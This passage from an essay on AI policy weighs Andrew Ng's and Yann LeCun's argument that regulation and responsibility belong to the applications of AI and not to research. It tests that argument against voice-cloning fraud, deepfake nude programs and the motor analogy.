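The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar point that March. A marketer and a fraudster may ask a model for the same persuasive email, so the model cannot distinguish between them. They differ in whom they target and where the email's link leads. This gives Ng's view a moral basis as well as an economic one. The people who apply a model know its purpose and users, which its author often does not, and they can test it where it will be used.

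LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took nearly the same position. He wanted governments to regulate products but not research and development, and warned that developers would stop work on their technology if they were liable for bad products built on it. Meta, which gave away powerful models, stood to gain from such a rule, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Both men were mainly arguing about law, and much of their case depends on the effects of legal liability. A developer who fears lawsuits may release nothing. A moral duty to spend an afternoon thinking about fraud before uploading a voice model does not have that effect. Someone can consistently oppose a law against publishing the model and still blame the team that published it carelessly. Ng does more than the law requires in his own work, and has said that his investment fund dropped financially sound projects on ethical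 grounds.

The analogy works best for research that is far from any particular use. A motor has many harmless uses, and a bomb maker still has to supply the rest of the bomb. For some AI research, one or both of these conditions don't hold. A program that turns ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes has few harmless uses. A voice-cloning model has many, but a fraudster can use it without adapting it and needs to supply only a recording and a phone number.

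In August 2024, Ng praised a US bill against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and a federal ban on fake product reviews because both targeted harmful applications. He could say that the program for faking nudes is already an application, so its author is responsible as the person who applied the technology. For the voice model, he and LeCun could reply that the fraud is the application, that fraud is already illegal, and that restricting the model would mostly hurt patients.

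The answer about nudes is convincing, but accepting it means giving up the claim that researchers as a group bear no responsibility. Responsibility then depends on how close a release is to finished use, and a researcher who uploads a trained model with a working demonstration has done most of what that use requires. The reply about voices is weaker, since the team could have served those patients through their clinics. The motor analogy fits general-purpose models even less well, because turning a motor into a weapon requires the ability to build one, whereas a user can often turn a language model to a new purpose by typing a sentence.
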